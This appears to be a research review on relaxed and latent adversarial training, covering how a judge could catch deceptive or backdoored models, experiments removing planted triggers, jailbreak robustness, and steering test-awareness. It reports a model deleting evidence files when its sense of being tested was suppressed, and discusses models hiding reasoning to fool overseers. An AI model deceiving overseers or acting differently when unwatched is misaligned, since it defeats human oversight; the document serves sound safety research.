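The penalty in relaxed adversarial training is only as good as the judge's estimates, and the judge is Amp(M), a person consulting copies of M, the model being judged. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* therefore splits the question of whether the method can work into two problems. The recursion problem is how Amp(M) can stay acceptable when M isn't. The oversight problem is how an acceptable Amp(M) can turn an unacceptable M into an acceptable one. Developers would need to solve both, because the judge may fail to understand M even if it is honest, and may give estimates that favor M even if it understands M perfectly.

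### A judge that consists of the model

Hubinger's remedy for the recursion problem, which he described to Dai, is to use an older, trusted version Mᵢ as the judge, with Amp(Mᵢ) checking the new model before it can learn to deceive its judge. The remedy allows for the new model becoming unacceptable well before then, even at the next training step, as long as it can't yet hide this.

If the check finds a fault, a binary search can find the step that introduced it, so that developers know where to restart training. Amp(Mᵢ) inspects the middle version, keeps the half that must contain the first faulty one, and repeats. For 1,000 versions, this takes about ten inspections.

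The search is reliable only if a fault persists once it has appeared. It could miss a fault that appeared at version 300 and was gone by version 500. Missing it might be harmless, but Hubinger also worried about models that influence their own training, and he thought ruling this out would require inspecting the whole training process.

The chain of trusted versions also needs a first version that people can trust. Hubinger expected early models to be simple enough for a person with good interpretability tools (tools for working out what happens inside a model) to understand without a model's help. He also expected the person to drop out fairly soon, leaving copies of M to consult each other. Confidence in the later judges would then rest largely on checks that people made when the models were much weaker.

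Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of argument in general. He doubted that a long series of small steps could safely take developers from a person to a very powerful AI if no single step could. Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI directly, at enormous expense, and that this was a good reason to expect amplification to be hard. He guessed that this was about half of their disagreement, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent, the standard way to train a model through many small adjustments, could ever achieve a worst-case guarantee.

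### Four conditions for good oversight

Suppose developers have solved the recursion problem and have an honest judge. Let ε be the highest chance of unacceptable behaviour they would tolerate over the whole period of use, say 0.1%. Hubinger then sets four conditions:

1. If the judge puts the risk below ε, the risk really is below ε.
2. If a model's risk is above ε, some description α would convince the judge of this.
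3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. There is an acceptable model, not too hard to find, whose risk the judge can confidently put below ε.

The judge's estimates can be accurate only if it knows roughly which inputs the model M will meet in deployment. It can be quite unsure about most descriptions, as long as good evidence about M can still lower its estimate. But if the judge learns how deployment differs from training, M may learn it too, and a deceptive model could use that knowledge to decide when to misbehave.

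The judge also has to predict M's behaviour on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger thought this might be manageable because a condition matters only if M can test for it. A model that can't recognise the factors of RSA-2048 can't behave differently when they appear in its input. Since Amp(M) can call copies of M, it should be able to identify every condition that M can test for. Informed oversight relies on the same hope, which fails if M has learned patterns that no series of subquestions reveals.

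One reader pointed out that the judge's forecast could also be circular. The inputs that arise in use depend partly on which model developers release, and that depends on the training the judge is guiding. If the adversary describes a trigger, the judge may expect training to remove it and so estimate that it will do no harm. The penalty then disappears, and without it, training may not remove the trigger. The reader suggested that the judge instead estimate what would happen if training stopped immediately and the current model were released, which seems to avoid the circularity.

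A sceptical judge makes it easier to expose bad models. Suppose the judge assumes a 10% risk for any model it can't read. A bad model then fails the test unless something in it convinces the judge that it's safe. The adversary only has to describe a plausible failure that the readable parts of the model don't rule out.

But an acceptable model whose workings the judge can't understand also gets an estimate of 10%. Its good behaviour doesn't help, because a deceptive model would behave just as well under observation. Training therefore has to find a model that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough for the judge to see that it is acceptable. Hubinger considered this the most critical condition and possibly much harder than the others. An acceptable model should try to make itself clear to the judge but might fail, just as a translator can't write down everything she knows about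 French.

Christiano framed part of this as the question of how much bigger a model must be if it has to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its task. One sceptic expected the answer to be discouraging, and compared the problem to training a model that is good at arithmetic but believes that 51 is prime. Everything else the model knows would keep leading it to 3 × 17. The comparison is most worrying if corrigibility means general deference to people who are often wrong. It seems to apply less to a narrow rule against deceiving them, which needn't conflict with anything the model knows.

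Hubinger also considered training several models and requiring them all to agree on each output. One acceptable model could then block unacceptable outputs from the others. If each of five models had an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was. But models from similar training runs are unlikely to be independent, and developers would need a reason to think that each one had a decent chance of being acceptable.

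### Models that would still get past the judge

A judge may correctly find M harmless and still miss a danger in a model that M trains. Suppose the transit model learns while in use, by fitting its own small predictor to each city's data and acting on its recommendations. Evidence that M is honest is little evidence about the predictor, because the judge oversaw M's training but not the predictor's. A deceptive M could search for predictors in a way that favours its own goals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that every approach to inner alignment has to deal with this problem.

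Another model might be harmless only because it hasn't yet concluded that deception serves its goals, as it would with more time to think or more information about its situation. The judge then has to establish that M isn't deceptive now and that nothing it encounters in use will make it deceptive. Other AI systems might deliberately look for situations that would make it deceptive.

This case also strengthens a more general objection, raised by a reader, that the adversary has a harder job than M because it has to think of a dangerous situation in advance, while M only has to react when one arises. After talking to Hubinger, the reader thought the difference was smaller for a model that is already waiting for a signal. M must already represent that signal, so an adversary that can read M can find it. But if M would become deceptive only after learning something new, it may not represent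 any such signal yet, and the adversary has to predict where M's reasoning would lead.

M could also learn its own version of the judge's standard. This would be useful if M used it to avoid unacceptable behaviour, but M could also use it to predict which misbehaviour the judge will overlook, and misbehave only in those ways. Hubinger suggested giving the judge a record of how M's version developed, so that the judge could check whether training had shaped it to deceive. The record might reveal the purpose of M's version even when the judge can't see where it differs from the real standard.

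### What the judge would have to read

Nearly all these difficulties depend on how well the judge can see what M is doing. Hubinger concluded that his proposal should mostly work if M could make itself transparent enough for Amp(M) to verify it, without becoming much harder to find or much worse at its task. He thought the approach had little chance if no method could achieve this.

To say what would be enough, he started from an idea of Christiano's called ascription universality. Roughly, one system meets this standard with respect to another if we would trust its predictions over our own on any question, whatever we learned about what either system believes. Oversight requires this only for questions that bear on whether M is acceptable, most of which concern M's internal workings. Amp(M) therefore has to know more about M than M knows about itself. In practice, Hubinger thought, the judge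 would need to read several things from the model:

- What M knows about the world, including knowledge that affects its answers without appearing in them. The transit model might know that a contractor is close to bankruptcy and never mention it.
- Which factors influence its decisions most. If M behaves acceptably only under some condition, the judge should be able to see that its behaviour depends on that condition.
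- What M would do in situations that nobody can create, such as reading the factors of RSA-2048.
- What M is trying to achieve, if it searches for plans, and how it chooses between them.

Developers could inspect a finished model for this information, reward it during training for being easy to interpret, or build it from parts that are easier to interpret. Hubinger expected to need some combination of these. One possibility was to separate a model into its picture of the world, its method of searching for plans, and its objective. The judge could then check that the objective was right and that the other two parts didn't favour any particular values.

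Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, was somewhat sceptical of this as a plan. He guessed that intelligence could take many forms that don't divide neatly into those parts. If he was right, there may be no separate objective for a judge to read. He left the criticism out of his newsletter because he couldn't say exactly what bothered him.

Hubinger's alternative was a model that only predicts and has no objective. People would use its knowledge to make their own decisions. One reader objected that predicting well may require searching for solutions. For example, to forecast Apple's share price on the day it announces a new iPhone, a sufficiently accurate model might try to solve a technical problem itself to see whether Apple's engineers could have solved it. By 2020, Hubinger called it an open question whether anyone could sensibly separate prediction from optimization.

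Reading a smaller part of the model might still be useful. If developers could see what M believes about the differences between training and deployment, they could use M only in situations where it couldn't tell the two apart. The arithmetic for random failures would then apply, so a long enough record of good behaviour in testing would be evidence about M's average behaviour, though M might still misbehave on rare occasions.

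### How much can researchers read?

By 2025, researchers could read some of this from working models. Anthropic's experiment with suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is a modest version of what Hubinger wanted, because it gives evidence about behaviour in a situation testers can't easily create. But the researchers already knew to look for a suspicion of being tested, and they would have had much more trouble with a condition nobody had thought of.

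Another Anthropic experiment that year supports Hubinger's emphasis on a model's history. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only question the model did not. However, the researchers had planted the objective, and the successful teams knew they were looking for something odd.

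Coverage was much weaker. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced its answers, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI and that developers should treat it as one layer of defence among several.

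A partial view of a bad model can raise enough doubt for a sceptical judge to reject it. To clear a good model, however, the judge has to know that the parts it can't read contain nothing dangerous. A method that gives partial insight into a quarter of prompts is far from providing that assurance. Hubinger thought clearing good models was the hardest condition to meet, and it is also the one the evidence supports least.

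### Training against the judge

Better interpretability might not be enough if the judge's estimate is used as a penalty in the training loss. Training may lower the penalty by making M acceptable, or by making M's flaws harder for the judge to detect. A reader of Hubinger's essay warned that the second outcome would be worse than having no penalty, because training would in effect have taught M to be deceptive.

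Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He replied that the judge has to work only until M would have become deceptive, so it doesn't have to outwit a deceptive model. Before then, nothing in M is trying to fool the judge, and the only danger is that training happens to find a model that exploits the judge's mistakes. He regarded this as an ordinary and solvable case of overfitting.

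He hoped to make such mistakes rarer by having the judge check whether the model is myopic, which should be easier than checking for deception. A myopic model chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what Amp(M) would say, regardless of their consequences. A model that deceives its trainers so that it can act on its goals later has to take consequences into account, so it must stop being myopic first. If the judge detects that change, training can correct the model before it has a reason to hide anything.

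The argument makes the judge's task easier, but it relies on the judge noticing every departure from myopia in time. *An overview of 11 proposals* acknowledges that training might still produce "obfuscated models that pass oversight" because it optimized them to pass. Later checks would then start with a judge that had already approved the wrong model. The risk is greater when M also learns its answers from the judge's approval.

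Developers could avoid some of this pressure by using the judge only to accept or reject finished models. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* suggests that a helper model is less likely to be exploited in that role than when it supplies the training signal. But training would then get no guidance towards models that will pass, and developers might have to discard one model after another. M would also have had time to become deceptive before they inspected it.

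Hubinger considered but rejected a compromise in which M must pass the judge's check but gains nothing by exceeding it. He thought transparency was likely to be so hard to achieve that training would need to push towards it constantly. He also thought that many models would have goals of their own that gave them a reason to fool the judge, even if training didn't reward it.

Another critic thought Hubinger was too pessimistic about models that had already become deceptive. Hubinger believed that developers had "already lost" if they had to determine whether an arbitrary finished model was deceptive. The critic replied that an overseer trained on the whole task of detecting deception could become very good at it, unless the model was much smarter than the overseer. Giving the overseer a fixed set of interpretability tools might limit it, because the tools would not improve as the model found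 ways around them. Whether such overseers would work is largely an empirical question, and the only support in the original exchange was an analogy with other systems in which two networks train against each other.

### Conditions that never arise and triggers that nobody can read

The adversary may also describe a condition that no input can satisfy. A perfect judge would assign it a probability of zero, but a real judge often can't recognize that it is impossible. If the judge assigns a 1% probability to the condition arising and a 98% probability to M misbehaving if it does, the penalty is about 1%, ten times the tolerated risk in the earlier example.

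This does little damage if training can delete the rule, because an acceptable model doesn't need a rule like "misbehave if this happens". Someone suggested that the adversary could find a circuit that makes the model misbehave if someone has factored RSA-2048, and remove the condition. A model that misbehaves after such a small change is suspect, even if the condition never occurs. Flagging is more of a problem when the suspicious part is useful. The same test might flag a model that can predict how a dishonest opponent would act, since a small change could make the model act that way itself. The transit model needs that ability to spot a contractor's tricks.

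An adversary can make such an edit only if it can find the circuit. Computer code can hide a rule so well that reading the code doesn't reveal it, and a neural network could in principle do the same. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that if an attacker may choose the trigger freely, the defender can in general do no better than chance.

A sceptic raised a similar worry with Christiano. A model might devote 99% of its thinking to behaving exactly as a corrigible model would and the other 1% to working out whether it could safely misbehave. The sceptic argued that the model could hide this 1% in so many ways that only a complete understanding of its internals would reveal it.

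Christiano denied that this followed, because ordinary training involves no clever attacker trying to hide something. As he had argued about malign failures in general, a harmful scheme should rely on parts of the model that are active during training, where people can study them. If the model tries to conceal its reasoning, the overseer can look for the concealment.

He also thought the adversary could succeed without understanding everything. It has to be much more likely to find a dangerous input during training than the model is to encounter one in use, and developers can improve those odds by giving the adversary an easier target. For example, they could have it search for any input on which the model's reasoning is even slightly suspicious, or on which the model fails to shut down a harmful plan it had started earlier.

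This is a good answer to the claim that only complete understanding is enough. It is weaker against a model that can tell which thoughts are suspicious and avoid having them until it has a real opportunity.

### Can the list of attacks ever be complete?

Hubinger argued that many attacks on the judge would use something M knows and the judge doesn't, and that informed oversight would prevent those. Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much, and that a strong argument would have to list every class and show that the overseer can catch them all.

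Hubinger agreed, but he hoped to make the list unnecessary. If researchers understood what transparent reasoning looks like, the judge could approve a model only after verifying that its reasoning was transparent. It would then need one test of transparency instead of a separate defence against each attack. This is a better strategy, but the difficulty then becomes finding a competitive model that can pass the test. Dai had also asked how the judge could avoid so many false alarms that the scheme became uncompetitive, and Hubinger could not yet answer.

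Shah doubted in 2019 that any of the methods Christiano had proposed could provide a guarantee. Nobody could know that an adversary had found every failure, or guarantee that transparency tools would show every possible failure in a form people understood. He still favoured more research on all these methods, because each would remove some failures.

Shah also questioned Christiano's argument that a malign failure must use parts of the model that are active during training. He thought the argument assumed that AI systems won't behave intelligently in situations unlike their training, and he wasn't confident of that, especially for a system with general intelligence.

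Christiano replied that he wasn't making that assumption, and that a model may well behave intelligently in new situations, but only by using parts that training had already developed. Shah said this made the argument clearer. The argument gives the overseer a good reason to study how the model works on its training inputs, but the overseer still needs a way to recognise what those parts would do in a situation that has never come up.

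## Does perturbing a model's internals do the same job?

If researchers can't create the situation in which a model would fail, they can try to create that situation's effect inside the model. Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. A trigger in the input can change the output only by changing these activations. In latent adversarial training, an adversary changes the activations directly, without having to find or describe the trigger, and training teaches the model to behave well despite the change.

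Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internals, is probably the closest researchers have come to running relaxed adversarial training. It began in computer vision as a way to make image classifiers resist small changes to pictures that takes little compute. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) applied it to failures that developers haven't foreseen. They thanked Christiano and Hubinger for their 2019 essays, along with Adam Jermyn, who wrote about the method in 2022.

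### One training step

Choose a layer and cut the model in two there. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns activations into an output. Each training input xᵢ has a desired output yᵢ, and the loss L measures how far the model's output is from it. The adversary adds a perturbation δᵢ, a list of changes to the activations whose total size can't exceed a limit ε. If θ stands for the model's weights, the objective is

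min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

The adversary chooses the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and training adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective, except that the adversary perturbs x instead of f(x).

On a single example, a training step goes like this:

1. The model reads an ordinary input without a trigger and computes its activations up to the chosen layer.
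2. The adversary calculates which small change to these activations would raise the loss fastest, and makes it. If the total change is now larger than ε, the adversary shrinks it to ε. It repeats this several times.
3. The rest of the model computes an output from the altered activations.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the same alteration would lead to an output closer to the desired one.

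Suppose the RSA-2048 model stores the result of its check as a single number at the chosen layer. The number is 0 for ordinary inputs and 5 for inputs that contain the factors, and the model misbehaves if it is above 3. An adversary that can change the number by up to 4 can raise it from 0 to 4 and make the model misbehave without knowing the factors. Training can then remove the rule. If the adversary can change the number by only 2, it can't raise it above 3, so training leaves the rule in place.

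The choice of layer also matters. At a layer before the model has done its check, the adversary would have to write the factors themselves into the activations, which is no easier than writing them into the prompt.

The limit ε replaces the pseudo-input α in defining the set of situations that the adversary may consider. If a trigger moves the activations by less than ε from those of a training input, the adversary can choose the resulting state. A model that behaves well in every state the adversary can choose will therefore also behave well when the trigger appears. The verification example relied on the same reasoning. In practice, though, the adversary searches in small steps and can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss does not prove that the model behaves well in all of these states.

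Some of the states within the limit correspond to no input. Casper and colleagues attribute the method's strength to this, because it lets the adversary reach failures that developers couldn't find by trying inputs. They also keep the altered activations between the lowest and highest values of the unaltered activations in the current batch, which makes the adversary less likely to reach states unrelated to real inputs.

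### Trials with planted triggers

Casper and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on images, text classification and text generation. They planted triggers in a model by training it on poisoned data. They then trained it further on data without triggers, using latent adversarial training, adversarial training on inputs or, as a control, random perturbations of the activations.

The image classifier, ResNet-50, had eight triggers, each of which made it give a particular wrong label. Four were small patches pasted onto a picture, and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. The team measured each method's trade-off between accuracy on clean pictures and accuracy on attacked ones. Compared with input-space training, latent training produced a 68% larger improvement against the patches and also against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Against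 the natural features, its advantage was only 1.5%. These triggers are the most like Hubinger's examples, where the condition is a fact about the world instead of a strange mark on the input.

For text classification, the team used Redwood's data on injuries in stories. The triggers were eight mislabelled passages, each repeated 250 times in the training data. Latent training was about 1% better than training that perturbed the numbers representing each word, both at making the model forget the triggers and at resisting attacks written by Redwood's contractors. That alternative was weaker than Redwood's own method because it never trained on text written by an attacker.

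The results for text generation were mixed. Llama-2-7B-chat learned to respond to eight keywords with nonsense, and the team tried to remove this behavior with two different sets of clean conversations. Latent training worked better with one set and input-space training with the other, even though the triggers were the same. With some settings, all three methods strengthened the triggers, as adversarial training had done in one case in *Sleeper Agents*.

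A developer who didn't know the triggers couldn't have noticed this. Choosing the layer poses the same problem. The team tried several and kept one that did well on both clean and attacked data, which a developer can only do with attacks they already know about. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less predictable than input-space training, and that nobody has a principled way to choose ε.

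### Aiming at a known kind of failure

The adversary in these trials only pushes the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. For each prompt they had a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ, such as instructions that a model ought to refuse to give. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely:

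min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Training then teaches the model to give the good answer under that perturbation. The adversary may alter activations only at the prompt tokens, so it can't directly force the words of the answer. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once usually gave better results.

The targeted version fits Christiano's view that unacceptable behaviour is easier to recognise than to trigger, because its adversary needs only examples of the behaviour.

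The team tested it on five language models in which other researchers had planted triggers. Each model gave harmful help whenever its prompt contained a certain string of characters. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that a developer wouldn't know the string and would have only a rough idea of the harmful answers, so they took their bad answers from a separate dataset. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, with and without the latent adversary. A reward model scored the results, giving safer answers higher scores. These are the average scores for three of the five triggers:

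| Trigger | Original model, trigger present | After DPO, trigger present | After DPO with latent adversary, trigger present | After DPO with latent adversary, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone often left most of the harmful behaviour in place. Adding the latent adversary greatly improved the scores and reduced performance on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Including rough guesses at the triggers in training gave a small further improvement.

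Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that this solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. The method made these triggers much weaker but did not fully remove them. In every row of the table, the trigger still lowers the score, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. The scores are also averages, so we can't tell from them whether a model still occasionally gives an answer as bad as before. And all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas the planted behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was most persistent in the largest models.

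The team also used the method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They gave Llama-3-8B either ordinary refusal training or a combination that included a latent adversary. When another model kept rewriting a harmful request, the attack succeeded 14.3% of the time after ordinary training and 3.3% after the combination. When the attacker wrote the beginning of the model's answer, the success rate fell from 13.5% to 6.8%. The combined training lowered the model's score on the general knowledge test by 2.6 percentage points. The team still found successful jailbreaks by hand.

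A third experiment tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. The researchers then retrained the models repeatedly on just two examples of what they were supposed to have forgotten. This restored about 75% of the lost performance in models trained without a latent adversary and about 60% in models trained with one. Much of the knowledge was therefore still there, and the training had mostly made it harder to reach. This is some reason to doubt that latent training deletes a bad rule rather than blocking the routes to it that the adversary happened to find. Sheshadri and colleagues left the study of what happens inside the models to later work.

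### Newer ways to remove triggers

Later papers have reported good results on planted triggers with other methods. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents one that uses triggers of known design to remove unknown ones. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, word, sentence and paragraph triggers still worked between 3% and 6% of the time on average after treatment. That rate would be too high for a model that could do irreversible harm whenever the trigger appeared, though it might be acceptable for a spam filter.

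Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, reduced the success rate to zero for triggers that make a model insert malicious code. Their method finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the trigger and edits the weights to suppress it. But someone has to identify the trigger first, a step that latent adversarial training was supposed to make unnecessary. They also report that existing defences change how models respond to harmless prompts, which can make the models less capable and less safe.

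Both results are for methods other than latent adversarial training, so it remains unclear whether that method's 2024 results hold for much larger models or for triggers that nobody planted.

### Making a test look like real use

Perturbations can also help researchers measure how a model that detects tests would behave in real use. A tester can change the activations that represent whether the model is being tested and observe how it behaves.

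The usual method starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the situation they describe. One might begin "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first, and averaging over the pairs, gives a direction v that points from testing towards real use. During a test, researchers add a multiple of v to the model's activations a at each step:

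a → a + αv

Here α is a number that sets the strength, not a pseudo-input. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones. The probe also classified current safety tests as tests, so the model probably had the information to recognise them.

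Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the most detailed attempt to use such directions on a deployed model. The researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to suspicion of being tested. Four came from pairs of prompts, and ten from a tool that splits activations into components people can label, such as "Fake or suspicious content". They suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically.

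The unmodified model never misbehaved, and in over 80% of the scenarios it said it might be in a test. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at worst in 8–9%. In one scenario, the model had shared company secrets and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. It normally refused, but with one direction suppressed it deleted the files.

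Strong interference in any direction can damage a model's judgment, so Anthropic also suppressed ten random components with the same strength, and none caused misbehaviour. That is good evidence that the chosen directions mattered, but not that they represent only a suspicion of being tested. Suppressing a direction that also represents some of the model's caution would give the same result. In the case of the deleted files, the model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when it misbehaves without interference, and Anthropic thought the perturbation might have made it think less clearly.

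The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced only one or a few misaligned actions, which is too few to conclude much from. It produced none in a test about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the finished model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that its behaviour had also improved for other reasons.

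Later models gave broadly similar results. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic reports modest increases in that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The passage also suggests a different explanation, that models may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. If so, the model would do this in real use too, and suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors and can largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

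### Does the perturbation put the model in the right state?

These results are only as reliable as the perturbation, and two studies from 2026 give reasons for caution. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction of this kind in six open models. In each model, at least one layer separated tests from real conversations fairly well. But on a given prompt, a model's position along the direction barely predicted whether it would mention being tested. Pushing four of the models towards the testing end made them mention tests more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. At high strengths, one of the four sometimes returned nothing.

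The second study had a more direct way to check whether a perturbation had worked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, the symbol appeared 99.7% of the time. Pushing the activations towards real use reduced this only to 90.6%, while adding a sentence to the instructions saying that this was not an evaluation reduced it to 0.1%.

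On requests for harmful help, the perturbation worked much better, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.2%. It seems to have worked where the model was only slightly suspicious and mostly failed where the signs of a test were obvious. The comparison with the written sentence is a little unfair, because the researchers had trained the model to connect the symbol with being evaluated, and a model that wanted to deceive its testers would have no reason to believe the sentence. Still, a tester who saw only the perturbed model's good behaviour on exam questions could easily have assumed it no longer suspected a test.

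Donnelly and colleagues also tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before the symbol appeared. None of the three families of interpretability tools they used did this reliably. At the most informative point, the best tool's median score was 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge in Hubinger's proposal would have to read much more than this from a model.

A model might also notice the perturbation. Heidari and colleagues cite 2026 work by Fornasiere and colleagues reporting that language models recognise random noise added to their activations. If a deceptive model could also recognise an adversary's perturbations, it could treat them as another sign that it was being tested.

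### What is missing compared with the 2019 proposal

Hubinger's penalty multiplies the chance that a situation will arise by the chance that the model will then behave unacceptably. Latent adversarial training replaces the second factor with a direct test, in which the model runs from the altered activations and the loss measures its behavior. This avoids one of the hardest parts of the original proposal, which is predicting how the model would respond. Training can also use the loss directly to calculate how each weight should change.

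Latent adversarial training has no replacement for the first factor, though. The adversary may use any perturbation smaller than ε, and size is a poor guide to likelihood. A trigger that many users will type could change the activations a lot, while a tiny perturbation could correspond to an input that nobody will write, or to no input at all. With a large enough ε, the adversary can make any model do anything. Christiano's unfair descriptions caused the same problem, but here no judge can dismiss a perturbation as unlikely. Developers can only rule out such perturbations by choosing a smaller ε, which may also exclude real triggers.

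People also can't read a perturbation, because it is a list of thousands of numbers for each word fragment in the prompt. From a description such as "any input containing the factors of RSA-2048", an overseer can learn what to worry about and what to look for in similar models. If training against perturbations removes a failure, the developers may never learn what would have caused it, and without knowing that, they can't follow Christiano's advice to treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the project.

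Someone also has to supply the good and bad answers. This is easy for requests that a model should refuse. It is much harder for a cost estimate that the transit model has skewed in a contractor's favour, because a person may be unable to tell it from an unbiased one. Amplification was supposed to help with these cases, but the experiments on latent adversarial training don't use it.

The experiments on evaluation awareness come closer to the proposal in that the researchers start with a condition stated in words, such as "this is a real scenario". That condition will certainly hold in deployment, so nobody has to estimate its probability. But the researchers chose the condition themselves, whereas Hubinger wanted an adversary to search for it.

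None of the systems described here has both an adversary that states conditions in words and an amplified judge that estimates how likely those conditions are and what the model would do under them. In *Sleeper Agents*, the adversary wrote in words but had to produce actual prompts. Developers could try having an adversary propose a condition, turning it into a perturbation, running the model under it, and having a judge estimate how likely the condition was to arise. They would still need to know that the perturbation had put the model in the described state, and Donnelly and colleagues found that a perturbation can fail to do this even for a condition as simple as not being in a test.

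## Can the chance of failure be estimated without finding a failing input?

Latent adversarial training shows how a model behaves in a given internal state, but not how likely that state is. Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wants to use a model's structure to estimate how often it would fail, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents such estimates as a way to do relaxed adversarial training.

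The calculation involves a model M, a distribution D of inputs, and a detector C that recognises catastrophic actions. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D

In Hubinger's penalty, a judge estimates the probability of failure by reasoning about a description. ARC wants an algorithm to compute it from the weights of the model M. The adversary can still help by choosing the input distribution D. A red team that never finds a failing input may still have a way of writing inputs that would produce one failure in a trillion attempts. ARC hopes to estimate that rate without making the attempts.

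Suppose the RSA-2048 model misbehaves whenever its input contains one of the two factors, each about 1,024 bits long. If D supplies random numbers of that length, about two in 10³⁰⁸ will be factors. An estimator that can read the rule could calculate this probability without factoring anything, and training could lower the estimate by removing the rule. But the estimate doesn't measure the real danger, because someone may publish the factors. ARC acknowledges that a deceptive model could choose a puzzle like this because it predicts that someone will solve it. To estimate the real risk, developers would need as much information as the model has about the inputs it will receive.

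ARC argues that even rough estimates could expose deception. A deceptive model that recognises tests almost perfectly will still occasionally mistake a test for real use, whereas a benign model should practically never cause an elaborate catastrophe by accident. Their failure rates could therefore differ enormously even if both are too low to observe. The argument holds only if the detector used has at least some chance of recognising each catastrophe, since a deceptive model could otherwise choose actions that the detector always misses.

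### Two signals that never occur together

Suppose a network fails only when two internal signals, A and B, are both extreme. In a million sampled inputs, each signal is extreme 100 times, but never on the same input. From the samples alone, a tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about three in a million. But if the signals are independent, the rate is

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

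A model that fails on one question in 100 million would fail about ten times in a billion questions. ARC gives an example with a much smaller chance of failure, in which an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 signals are extreme at once. If each signal is extreme on one input in 100, multiplying the 20 chances gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰.

The exact formula is P(A) · P(B | A), and the estimate replaces P(B | A) with P(B). If B is extreme on 1% of the inputs where A is, the true failure rate is one in a million, which is 100 times the estimate, and a million samples still have a 37% chance of containing no failure. The estimate can also be too high, because the network may be built so that A and B can never be extreme together, in which case it never fails.

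Networks can easily contain hidden dependence, because later layers may repeat work done by earlier ones. In ARC's example, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that models one layer at a time and can't follow the computation will treat them as independent coin flips and put the chance of agreement at 50%. With 30 such checks, it would put the chance that all of them agree at about one in a billion. If the network fails when all the checks agree and a one-in-a-billion signal is present, the estimate will be a billion times too low, and ordinary sampling is unlikely to reveal the mistake because failures are so rare.

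ARC concluded that an estimator has to consider all the layers together. But if it allows only combinations of activations that a real input could produce, it can't give a positive estimate unless a failing input exists, and finding out whether one exists may be infeasible. If it also allows impossible combinations, it may predict failures that can't happen, for instance because the model checks its own work.

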